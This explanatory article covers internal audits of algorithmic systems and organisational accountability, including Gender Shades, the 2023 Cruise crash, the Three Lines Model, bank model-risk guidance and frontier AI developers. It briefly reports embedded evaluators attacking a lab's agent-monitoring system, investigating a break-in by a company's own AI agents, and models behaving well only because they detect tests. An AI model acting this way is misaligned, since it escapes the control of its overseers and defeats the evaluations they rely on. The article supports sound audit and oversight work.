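# Internal audits of algorithmic systems and who answers for what the systems do

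## What is an internal audit of an algorithmic system?

An algorithmic system is a computer system that makes, recommends or carries out decisions, together with the people, data and procedures around it. Examples include software that ranks job applicants, social network feeds, and scores that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. An audit is a systematic check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, by someone with some independence from the people being checked. An audit is internal if the auditor belongs to the organisation that builds or uses the system.

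The people and procedures belong in the definition because the same software can be harmless in one setting and risky in another, and an auditor who looked only at the software would miss the difference. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that if one AI model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, only the screening may call for an independent evaluation.

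### Object, criteria and auditor

Every audit needs an object, a set of criteria and an auditor. In a financial audit, the object is a company's financial statement, the criteria come from an accounting standard, and the auditor is a certified accounting firm (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). Algorithmic audits vary more. The object may be a single model, a finished product, training data (the examples a model learns from) or the way a company manages risk. The criteria may be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate.

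*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires an auditor to be, at minimum, operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system. Employees of the same organization can meet this requirement if they are separate enough from the builders, or if the audit process is distinct from the engineering process. The paper also requires an audit to have a concrete target and some aim of holding someone accountable, so its survey excludes studies of hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves.

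An auditor compares a product with expectations that someone has already written down. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), which has eight Google employees among its nine authors, distinguishes auditing from ordinary quality assurance with the example of a power plant that produces electricity reliably while it pollutes its surroundings. An AI system can likewise pass every engineering test and still break the ethical commitments of the company that made it. Auditing also differs from an algorithmic impact assessment, which *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) describes as a more open-ended inquiry into the effects of a deployment.

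No universal standard for ethical AI existed in 2020, so Raji and colleagues proposed that internal auditors use the organisation's own published AI principles. They acknowledged that critics found such principles vague and short on accountability. An auditor who relies on them can show that a product violates the organisation's principles, but has little basis for showing that the principles are too weak.

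### Who counts as an insider

Writers on audits often sort them into first-, second- and third-party audits, but disagree on how to define each type. Raji, Xu and colleagues report a convention from other fields, in which a company conducts first-party audits of its own products and the other party to a contract conducts second-party audits. For example, a city government might check a product for bias before buying it. An ostensibly independent body conducts third-party audits, usually under preset standards. Their examples of third-party auditors are the US Food and Drug Administration, when it examines a medical AI tool before sale, and Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

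Much of the literature on AI uses the same terms differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines first-party auditors as in-house teams, second-party auditors as contractors, and third-party auditors as those with no contract with the organisation. Under these definitions, the Facebook engagement would be second-party.

Sources disagree on whether a consultancy that a company hires to check its recruitment software is an internal auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls it a second-party auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it "external" and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the company did not hire. Birhane and colleagues call the consultancy internal, because a contract ties it to the company. Schuett notes the odd result that METR, a research organisation that has tested models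 for the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, would then be an internal auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats the consultancy's work as a form of self-assessment unless robust safeguards prevent conflicts of interest.

The disagreement is about what compromises an auditor. Schuett focuses on membership of the organisation, Birhane and colleagues on the contract, and the assurance framework on the safeguards around the contract. Employment is the simplest test, and by that test the consultancy is external. But the test is little help in deciding whether to believe the consultancy, because that depends on who pays, who sets the scope and who controls publication.

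Two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, worked as contractors to audit the candidate-screening product sold by the company pymetrics. They examined the code and tested it on deliberately biased data, which most outsiders don't get to do. The company then marketed the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many researchers objected to that label in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

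In 2026 another arrangement blurred the boundary between internal and external audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. In March one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in by the company's own agents. The investigators at OpenAI had much less access than an employee. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they worked from seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. Anthropic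 and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, though Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. Embedded evaluators are employed outside the company but have close to internal access, and their freedom to publish depends on terms they negotiate with the company.

### Two meanings of "internal audit"

The phrase "internal audit" has two meanings. The looser one covers any audit by an organisation's own people. Raji and colleagues use the phrase this way, and have in mind a dedicated team of employees who examine a particular product during development and report mainly to colleagues and managers.

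In corporate governance, "internal audit" is a technical term for a department. As Schuett describes it, the department evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. It is organisationally independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. A chief audit executive typically leads it. In the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing risk work, this department is the third line.

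Suppose a company develops a camera that takes a picture when it detects a smile. A product auditor of the kind Raji and colleagues describe would test whether the detector fails on some groups of faces. The internal audit function would check whether the company has a reliable process for finding such failures and whether the board hears about them. A company can have one kind of audit without the other. *Who Audits the Auditors?* lists Facebook's Responsible AI team, Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency, and Accountability team and Google's Ethical AI group among first-party auditors, and notes that many large technology companies placed such teams within their engineering departments. Auditors in that position have a close view of the product but lack the separation from management that defines corporate internal audit.

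### Why audits moved inside

Outsiders carried out some of the most influential early audits of algorithmic systems. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, a set better balanced by sex and skin type than existing ones. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels. Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through each company's public interface in April and May 2017.

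Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates differed widely by group. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% with Microsoft's product, 34.5% with Face++ and 34.7% with IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8%. Photo quality could have explained the difference, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which had comparable resolution and a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern.

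The audit also shows the limits of testing a system from outside. All three products were already on sale. Two returned only a label, while IBM's also returned a confidence score. None of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could suggest that the data had underrepresented certain facial geometries or styles of gender presentation, but they could not check.

Raji and colleagues argued for internal audits partly because outside audits tend to happen after release, when a system may already have harmed people. They argued that outside auditors also see only outputs, because companies often protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. An employee can read the design documents, interview the engineers and test a version that nobody outside has seen. Based on the findings, the company can change or abandon the product before anyone has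 used it. Raji and colleagues did not want internal audits to replace external ones, and expected internal audits to produce documents that outsiders could use.

The argument from timing is the stronger of the two, since outsiders can rarely test an unreleased product unless its developer gives them access. The argument from access needs qualification, because access matters more for some questions than for others. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing capacity. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers that the researchers had trained. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals. In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's answer with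 its answer to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive.

This is consistent with *Gender Shades*, which measured a disparity from outside with a well-chosen set of photographs. In the simulation, however, "access" means only access to a model's internal calculations. An auditor also needs design documents and conversations with engineers to learn why a disparity arose and who accepted it.

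Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, show how much of that knowledge stays inside a company even when it publishes its code. The social network X has released about 615,000 lines of code from the system that selects posts for its users. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision behind a user's timeline back through this code. At 13 points they could go no further, because the running system relies on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The release also contained old code that the current system no longer reaches, with 36 references that an auditor could have mistaken for further gaps. An employee with the right permissions could look up the missing settings or ask an engineer about the old code.

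Insiders have better access, but that does not make their conclusions more believable to the public. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a company's own statements may draw on substantial inside knowledge, but they are less credible than those of third parties without conflicts of interest, who often lack adequate access.

### What finance, aviation and medicine lent

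Raji and colleagues took much of their method from industries with a longer history of internal checks. Financial auditors faced the problem of opaque computing as early as the 1950s, when companies began to automate their accounts. At first, auditors continued with manual procedures and worked "around the computer". A scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation in the 1970s and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into the accounting systems themselves, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. The method also draws on a norm of access from finance, where internal auditors typically have an unrestricted right to the records and people they need.

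Internal audits of algorithmic systems borrow tools from aerospace for anticipating failures. Designers work through checklists, preferably with questions that require a description rather than a yes or no. They keep requirements traceable, so that anyone can follow a feature of the finished product back to the reason for it. They also carry out a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the foreseeable ways a design could fail and works out how to prevent or respond to them. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" reports no known earlier use of FMEA for the ethical risks of AI products at production scale.

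The idea that scrutiny should depend on intended use comes from medical device regulation. US regulation places a tongue depressor in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest, and by the same logic an algorithm that recognises cats needs less scrutiny than one that recognises tumours. Device makers must also keep a design history file, a running record of how they designed, tested and changed the product. Raji and colleagues adapted that file for algorithms and combined it with the other ideas they had borrowed in a five-stage procedure called SMACTR.

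Audit practices from industries such as aviation and medical devices transfer imperfectly to AI. Manufacturers in those industries tend to write down requirements first and then verify the product against them. AI teams work in fast cycles and often leave requirements undocumented, so an internal auditor may have to reconstruct them before checking anything. The older industries also have regulators. Raji and colleagues concede that internal audits there are only one part of a wider system of required checks, so it is hard to credit aviation's safety record, for example, to internal auditing alone.

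### The 2020 account of accountability

For Raji and colleagues, the purpose of an internal audit is accountability, which they define as "being responsible or answerable for a system, its behavior and its potential impacts". They argue that algorithms cannot be accountable, because they are "not moral or legal agents", but that the organisations that design and deploy them can be, through governance structures that direct and control the whole organisation.

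Both claims need more support than the paper gives them. Anyone who is answerable must be answerable to someone, but the definition does not specify who is entitled to ask for an explanation or what happens if the explanation is bad. An audit report that circulates only among managers does not settle either question. The paper supports its claim about algorithms only by citing a 2017 article by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant on the legal status of "synthetic persons". The claim also combines moral agency with legal personhood, though something could have one without the other. A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and whom others can properly praise or blame. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The law already treats companies as legal persons without first settling whether they can deserve blame.

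## What does it take for an organisation to be answerable for a system?

Raji and colleagues left open who may demand an answer from an organisation about its system. Much of the later research on algorithms takes its answer to that question from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In 2007, when critics were complaining that the European Union had gained power without answering properly to anyone, Bovens wanted a test that a researcher could apply to a particular agency, and he set out his approach in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. People often call an organisation "accountable" as general praise for being open, fair or well run, a sense Bovens thought too vague to test.

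### An actor and a forum

For Bovens, an actor is accountable if it owes some forum an explanation of what it did and a defence of why it did so. The forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and consequences may follow for the actor. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum need not be the actor's employer. For example, a court can call a ministry to account without having delegated any power to it.

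Several familiar practices fail this test. A publicity campaign promotes conduct without justifying it. When a company consults community groups before a launch, their advice may improve the product, but nobody judges what the company has done. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, though people who expect to answer later often adjust their plans in advance.

The obligation can be informal, and an organisation can impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit. A company that creates an accountability relationship by choosing to audit itself can also choose to end that relationship.

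Scholars disagree about the role of consequences in accountability. Bovens treats the possibility of sanctions as essential, whether or not the forum ever uses them. He prefers the word "consequences", though, because some effective forums have no formal power to punish. An ombudsman may secure redress by persuasion, for example, and an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. A veto, a lost career or an uncomfortable television appearance can also count as a consequence.

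The political scientist Staffan Lindberg requires less. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) explains that his definition gives the forum a right to punish an actor who fails to inform or justify, but treats punishment for the conduct itself as a separate matter. If a lender reports candidly that its scoring model wrongly rejects applicants from one district, it has met its obligation under Lindberg's definition. Under Bovens's, the regulator can also judge the rejections, and the lender may face consequences for them. Bovens's definition fits algorithmic harm better, since a candid report doesn't help the applicants who were wrongly rejected.

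### Three phases, and what goes wrong in each

Giving an account has three phases: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum reaches a judgement that may have consequences. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, brought this scheme into research on algorithms through a review of 242 articles. The phases can vary independently. For example, an actor may provide a great deal of information but face hardly any questioning. Wieringa therefore recommends assessing each phase separately.

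Suppose a city uses software to pick out welfare claims for fraud investigation, with the city council as the forum. If officials report only how much money the software recovered, councillors do not learn how many honest claimants it flagged and have no reason to ask. If officials instead hand over a complete technical file that no councillor can follow, the council cannot test the officials' reasons. Kemper and Kolkman, whose work Wieringa draws on, argue that an account needs a "critical audience" that understands the subject well enough to challenge it.

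The council might also understand everything and object strongly, but have no power over the budget, the contract or the officials, who could then carry on as before. Bovens would say the officials had provided information but nobody had held them to account.

### Transparency, explanation, blame and liability

Transparency helps a forum but cannot replace one, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it or to answer questions about it. X's release of its ranking code, for example, did not entitle Bekavac and Mayer to have the company fill the gaps they found. Wieringa describes transparency as an invitation to see for yourself how a system works, whereas an accountable actor has to tell you how it works and why.

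Explainability is narrower still. An explainable model lets someone trace how it reached an output, for example which facts about an applicant lowered a credit score. The trace does not show the applicant why the lender considered the model good enough to use, who accepted its error rate, or why the lender wanted an automated score at all. Only people in the organisation can answer those questions, because they are about decisions people made.

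An organisation may have to answer for a harm even if it is not at fault and so not to blame, perhaps because it is the only party able to explain what happened or to pay for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm that he or she caused through faulty action. Cooper and colleagues hold that someone who is to blame for a harm is almost always answerable for it.

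In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the legal philosopher Antony Duff argues that answerability comes before liability in criminal law. A person who wounds an attacker has to answer for the wound in court, but a good answer, such as self-defence, prevents a conviction. By the same reasoning, a company can accept that it must explain a harm without conceding that it must pay for it. It can also pay without explaining, as when it settles a claim in confidence. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calls liability without accountability "punishment without proof".

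Philosophers often give "accountability" a narrower meaning than Bovens does. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker calls people answerable if it makes sense to ask for their reasons, and accountable if others may respond with anger or sanctions when they violate the demands of a relationship. Bovens's definition includes both. The distinction is still useful for organisations, because a company may willingly give its reasons but have arranged matters so that nobody can respond to bad ones.

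### Who answers for which decisions

Different people make the many decisions involved in an algorithmic system. Wieringa distinguishes decision makers, who specify what a system should do, from the developers who build it and the users who work with it. Their responsibilities can be hard to separate. Specifications often omit the balance between types of error, such as how many honest claimants a fraud detector may flag for each cheat it catches, so developers decide it in code, perhaps without noticing that the choice is an ethical one. A user's responsibility depends on how much control the user has. Someone who must approve every recommendation has more to answer for than someone who can only halt a process that otherwise runs automatically.

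The account an organisation must give also changes over a system's life. During planning, a forum can ask why the organisation wants the system and whose values went into the specification. During design and testing, it can ask why the team chose one model over another and what the rejected versions did. After release, it can ask what effects the system has had and whether it still suits its setting. Wieringa accepts that answering every question about every system would take too many resources, and suggests focusing on systems that substantially affect individuals.

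When outsiders cannot tell who in an organisation did what, they can hold the organisation itself to account, which Bovens calls corporate accountability. This is more complicated when the system was bought from a supplier, because at least two organisations are then behind it. Chaturvedi and colleagues address this problem for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their August 2026 framework, which draws on 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents, divides an application into four layers and does not include the model itself among those who answer.

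| Layer | Who answers | For what | Evidence a forum can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Model provider; anyone who trained it further | What the model is and how it came about | Model card, training-data record, version history |
| Application | Application developer; organisation using it | Sources, filters and limits on outputs | Logs, citations, uncertainty scores |
| Human oversight | Organisation using it; reviewing professional | Whether someone really checked the output | Review and override records |
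| Governance and redress | Organisation using it | Roles, audits, response to harm | Audit reports, incident records, minutes |

Chaturvedi and colleagues illustrate the layers with a doctor who uses an application to summarise a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs. The provider's records identify the model and version. The application retrieves medical guidelines, attaches a citation to each claim and withholds a warning in which it has low confidence. The doctor overrides an unsupported sentence and records the reason. Later, an audit finds that the application keeps withholding warnings in similar cases, and the hospital changes its configuration. A forum could later trace the whole sequence and put each question to the right party.

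An organisation may have to justify even a small technical setting. Suppose software checks an answer against reference documents and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. If the threshold for human review is 0.85, the answer goes to a person, but if the threshold is 0.70, it skips review. The right threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed errors, so Chaturvedi and colleagues want the organisation to record why it chose its threshold.

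The standards for judging an answer depend on the forum. A medical tribunal applies professional standards to a doctor and a court applies the law, while elected representatives may consider whether a policy was wise. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. An organisation's conduct can satisfy one forum and fail another, so calling the organisation "accountable" means little without naming the forum and the standard.

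The layers are least secure where one company depends on another. A hospital can order its own staff to change a review procedure but cannot order a model provider to disclose training data or give notice of an update. It can instead choose another model, negotiate a better contract or rely on regulation. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down at this boundary.

Their framework is a synthesis of other people's work, and nobody has tested it in a real deployment. It also assumes that a person reviews an output before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent that takes actions itself may finish one before a reviewer sees it. Their suggestion for agents is to have people authorise limits beforehand and to provide a way to interrupt and reverse actions. The underlying studies discuss disclosure and oversight most often, and enforcement and redress least.

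### Can a board or an ethics committee be a forum?

A company can reproduce all of Bovens's elements of accountability internally. Its board of directors can demand a report from the chief executive, question that report and dismiss the executive. This makes the board a real and potentially strong forum for holding management to account.

A board can make managers answerable to the company without making the company answerable to anyone else. When outsiders ask whether the company answers for its system, the company is the actor and the board is part of it. The directors may have approved the launch they are now reviewing, and they share the company's interest in a favourable conclusion.

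An ethics committee usually has less power than a board. It could still qualify as a forum if it can block a release, or if its objections go to directors who can. A committee that gives advice and never learns what became of it does not qualify. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a governance committee may meet regularly without any record of having changed a deployment decision. To find out whether a committee matters, an auditor should compare its minutes with the release history, since its charter shows only what it was meant to do.

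Internal forums can still be useful. Wieringa describes a study by Daniel Neyland, who helped design a surveillance system meant to meet ethical aims and followed the project's dealings with its ethics board. The project team took the board's questions away between meetings, and some carried over into future projects. Wieringa also argues that outside accountability depends on such practices. If nobody inside the organisation has asked for reasons or recorded them, a court or regulator that asks years later may find that none are available.

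An internal forum cannot by itself meet the claims of the people a system affects. Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum and the power to demand explanations. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) concludes that if organisations default to doing their own impact assessments with narrow technical measures, the people harmed may have no adequate way to contest the results.

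If the only forum is internal, a wrongly rejected job applicant depends on the employer's own staff to notice the error and take up the case. At a minimum, the employer owes the applicant notice that a system played a part, reasons specific enough to dispute, and access to someone with authority to change the decision. The employer would still be judging its own conduct, so the applicant also needs somewhere outside the company to complain. The law already requires some of this in some sectors. When a system affects many people slightly and none of them can be identified, individual appeals make less sense, and Chaturvedi and colleagues accept monitoring of overall effects instead.

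### Does having to answer improve decisions?

Bovens gives three main reasons for holding public bodies accountable: it lets citizens control them, curbs abuses of power, and helps them learn. The reason about citizen control does not transfer easily to a private company, which has no voters. The reason about learning does, but it rests on the psychological claim that people decide better if they expect to explain themselves.

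Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that its effects depend heavily on the kind of accountability. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how people reached their decisions.

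Other arrangements can make judgement worse. People who know what an audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, and those who learn about the audience only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done. Accountable people may also give weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they feel they should use all the information they have.

These results support starting audits before a product team has settled on a design, and using auditors who do not signal which answer they want. An audit done after launch for a manager who clearly wants approval combines two of the harmful conditions. The inference is indirect, because the experiments mostly tested individuals on short tasks, while a product team works for months under commercial pressure.

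Later work qualifies the advice to focus on process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for their results became more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge that made other people more accurate. Tournament forecasters also get clear and fairly prompt feedback, while an organisation may wait years to learn whom its system harmed, if it ever does, so it cannot rely on outcomes alone.

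*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) reports research by León and colleagues in which people under accountability pressure took longer to decide, and did worse on tasks with a better-performing AI partner. A company that makes its human reviewers personally answerable may therefore get slower decisions that are no better.

### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

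On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise, the car could not avoid hitting her. The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

In Bovens's terms, Cruise was the actor, and it had to explain both what its car did and what the company then told people about it. It faced several forums. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle safety for the federal government. California's Department of Motor Vehicles licensed the cars, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulated the taxi service. Journalists were an informal forum.

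The information phase went wrong almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that by the next morning the company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff planned to show officials the full video. Fortune (2024) reports that they never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the video "speak for itself", and that connection problems kept some officials from seeing it. The company sent officials the video in the following weeks. It gave journalists an incomplete version, which the lawyers attributed to a fixation on blaming the human driver.

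That failure also spoiled the discussion phase. Cruise had assumed that officials would ask questions and that it could then supply the details, but officials who had not seen the dragging did not know there was anything to ask about. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) recounts that Cruise's employees stayed silent while the video froze. The lawyers criticised the company for "a basic misunderstanding of what regulatory authorities need to know". An obligation to inform includes making sure that the forum has understood the important fact.

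Three regulators acted against Cruise. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its licence about three weeks after the crash. The Public Utilities Commission opened proceedings in which Cruise had to defend its conduct, and a judge told the company to attach the lawyers' report to its settlement proposal, according to a filing by Cruise (2024). The commission eventually fined it $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million.

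In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to agreed terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The agreement runs for three years (Claims Journal, 2024) and requires Cruise to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

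Cruise's lawyers and the prosecutors described the company's intentions differently. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, among other things, and did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the lawyers had examined the company's dealings with regulators generally, while the charge concerned a written record. Still, a body with the power to prosecute obtained an admission that the company's own inquiry had not.

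The inquiry was still valuable because it reconstructed who knew what and when, and Courthouse News reports that officials cited Cruise's timely internal investigation and offer of cooperation. Its mandate did not cover the safety of the cars, which the lawyers left to engineers. The criminal fine was also only for the false account of the crash, a penalty that even Lindberg's narrower definition would allow. It left others to judge whether the car should have pulled forward. The fines went to public funds, and any compensation for the woman was between her and the company.

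## Who inside an organisation audits its systems, and to whom do they report?

A board can hold managers to account only for what it knows, and it learns most of that from the managers themselves. Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Many companies therefore ask some employees to check the work of others and report directly to the board. Most listed companies divide this work using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association.

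### The Three Lines Model

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The product team that builds it is the first line. This team has ultimate responsibility for managing the product's risks, so it must test whether the software treats men and women alike. A risk, ethics or safety team is the second line. It sets limits on how far selection rates may differ, helps with the tests and challenges the results. The internal audit function is the third line and checks whether the whole arrangement works. Its auditors might review the last ten releases and find that the safety team waived its own limit four times without recording a reason.

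The company could divide powers among the three groups as follows.

| | Product team | Risk, ethics or safety team | Internal audit function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Design, and release within agreed limits | Limits, required tests and exceptions | What to audit, under a plan the board approves |
| Sees | Everything about its own product | Test results and incidents for all products | Any record, system or employee it needs |
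| Can stop a release? | Yes | Yes, if the company gives it that power | No, but it can take the matter to the board |
| Reports to | Business managers | A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer | The board, usually through its audit committee |

Companies differ on whether the safety team can block a release or only advise against it. Internal auditors normally have no veto, because auditors who had approved a release would later have to judge their own decision.

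Under this arrangement, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how much it can trust that assessment. In the hiring example, the risk officer might report that selection rates barely differ, and the audit executive might add that the team measured them on an outdated set of applicants.

The product auditors Raji and colleagues had in mind would usually belong to the second line. A board that hears them called "internal auditors" may wrongly think it has an independent check on management.

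Critics have proposed adding lines to the model. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, writing about banks in 2015, argued that business units have incentives to take risks and that the teams meant to restrain them often lack independence and expertise. They wanted to count external auditors and regulators as a fourth line. Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon argued in 2016 that the model gives too small a role to chief executives and boards, and proposed five lines that include both. Both criticisms suggest that separating auditors from management is not enough, though neither undermines the case for separating them.

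Assurance is an evidence-backed statement that controls are adequate and work. If compliance staff, internal auditors and outside firms all provide it separately, directors may suffer from "assurance fatigue" while some risks go unexamined. Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) standards therefore require the chief audit executive to coordinate with the other providers.

### How banks check their models

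Banks relied on quantitative models to approve loans and measure risk long before the current AI companies existed, and regulators developed detailed advice on checking these models. The main US text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

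SR 11-7 addressed the risk that a model can be wrong and the risk that a bank can use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a credit model that works well for mortgages may fail when a bank applies it to small businesses, and checking the mathematics alone would miss that failure.

The regulators wanted banks to have each model validated by people who had not built or used it and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the testing, but an independent person had to review that testing critically. Validators examined the model's design and the evidence for it, monitored the model in use, and compared its predictions with what later happened. They also looked at overrides, cases where staff rejected the model's output. If loan officers often overrode a model and did better as a result, it probably needed revision.

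SR 11-7's guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on a quick approval lacks the right incentives. To judge influence, the regulators suggested looking for cases where a bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. They were wary of relying on a model's users for this challenge, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

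Validators were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to more senior people. Risk-control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or use it only under tight constraints until it fixed them. Risk-control staff could grant temporary exceptions, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for completing validation.

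Internal auditors then examined the whole arrangement and reported to the board. They checked whether the bank's list of models was complete, whether validations happened on time and whether anyone enforced the limits on use, but they did not repeat the validators' work. They also assessed whether the validators had the skills, standing and incentives to report bad news. Auditors who had validated models themselves were not to take part in this assessment.

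### The guidance in force in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the change also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

In the new version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, regulators still expect effective challenge from people with expertise, sufficient independence and standing. But they now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They dropped the passages that gave validators explicit authority to challenge developers and gave control staff authority to restrict models. They also cut the long list of internal audit tasks to a few sentences that apply where internal audit is part of a bank's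 model risk management.

The change is partly in emphasis, because the 2011 text also said that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. Still, reporting lines are easier to verify than rigour. An examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of lending, but has to read the validation files to learn whether the validators asked hard questions.

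SR 26-2 is also weaker and narrower in other ways. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed model risk. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but not generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions itself.

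On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. It calls these systems "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. One of the framework's 16 components is internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC suggests basing controls more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication, since a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. US banks therefore have non-binding guidance for their older models and, for newer systems, a document from which they can learn what examiners may ask about.

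### The case for internal audit at AI companies

Schuett argues that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, should adopt the audit function that banks and other large companies already have. His main reason is that nobody else has the job of finding out whether a developer's risk management works.

Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but those tests can mislead. A developer may never test for a particular capability, or a model may behave differently in the laboratory than in use. The people running the tests may have built the model and want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it detects the test. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

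Auditors could also check whether a developer keeps its safety promises. At the time of Schuett's paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had committed to pausing development or release if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so employees have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. By attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents, auditors could find out whether employees had really considered the question or merely completed the paperwork.

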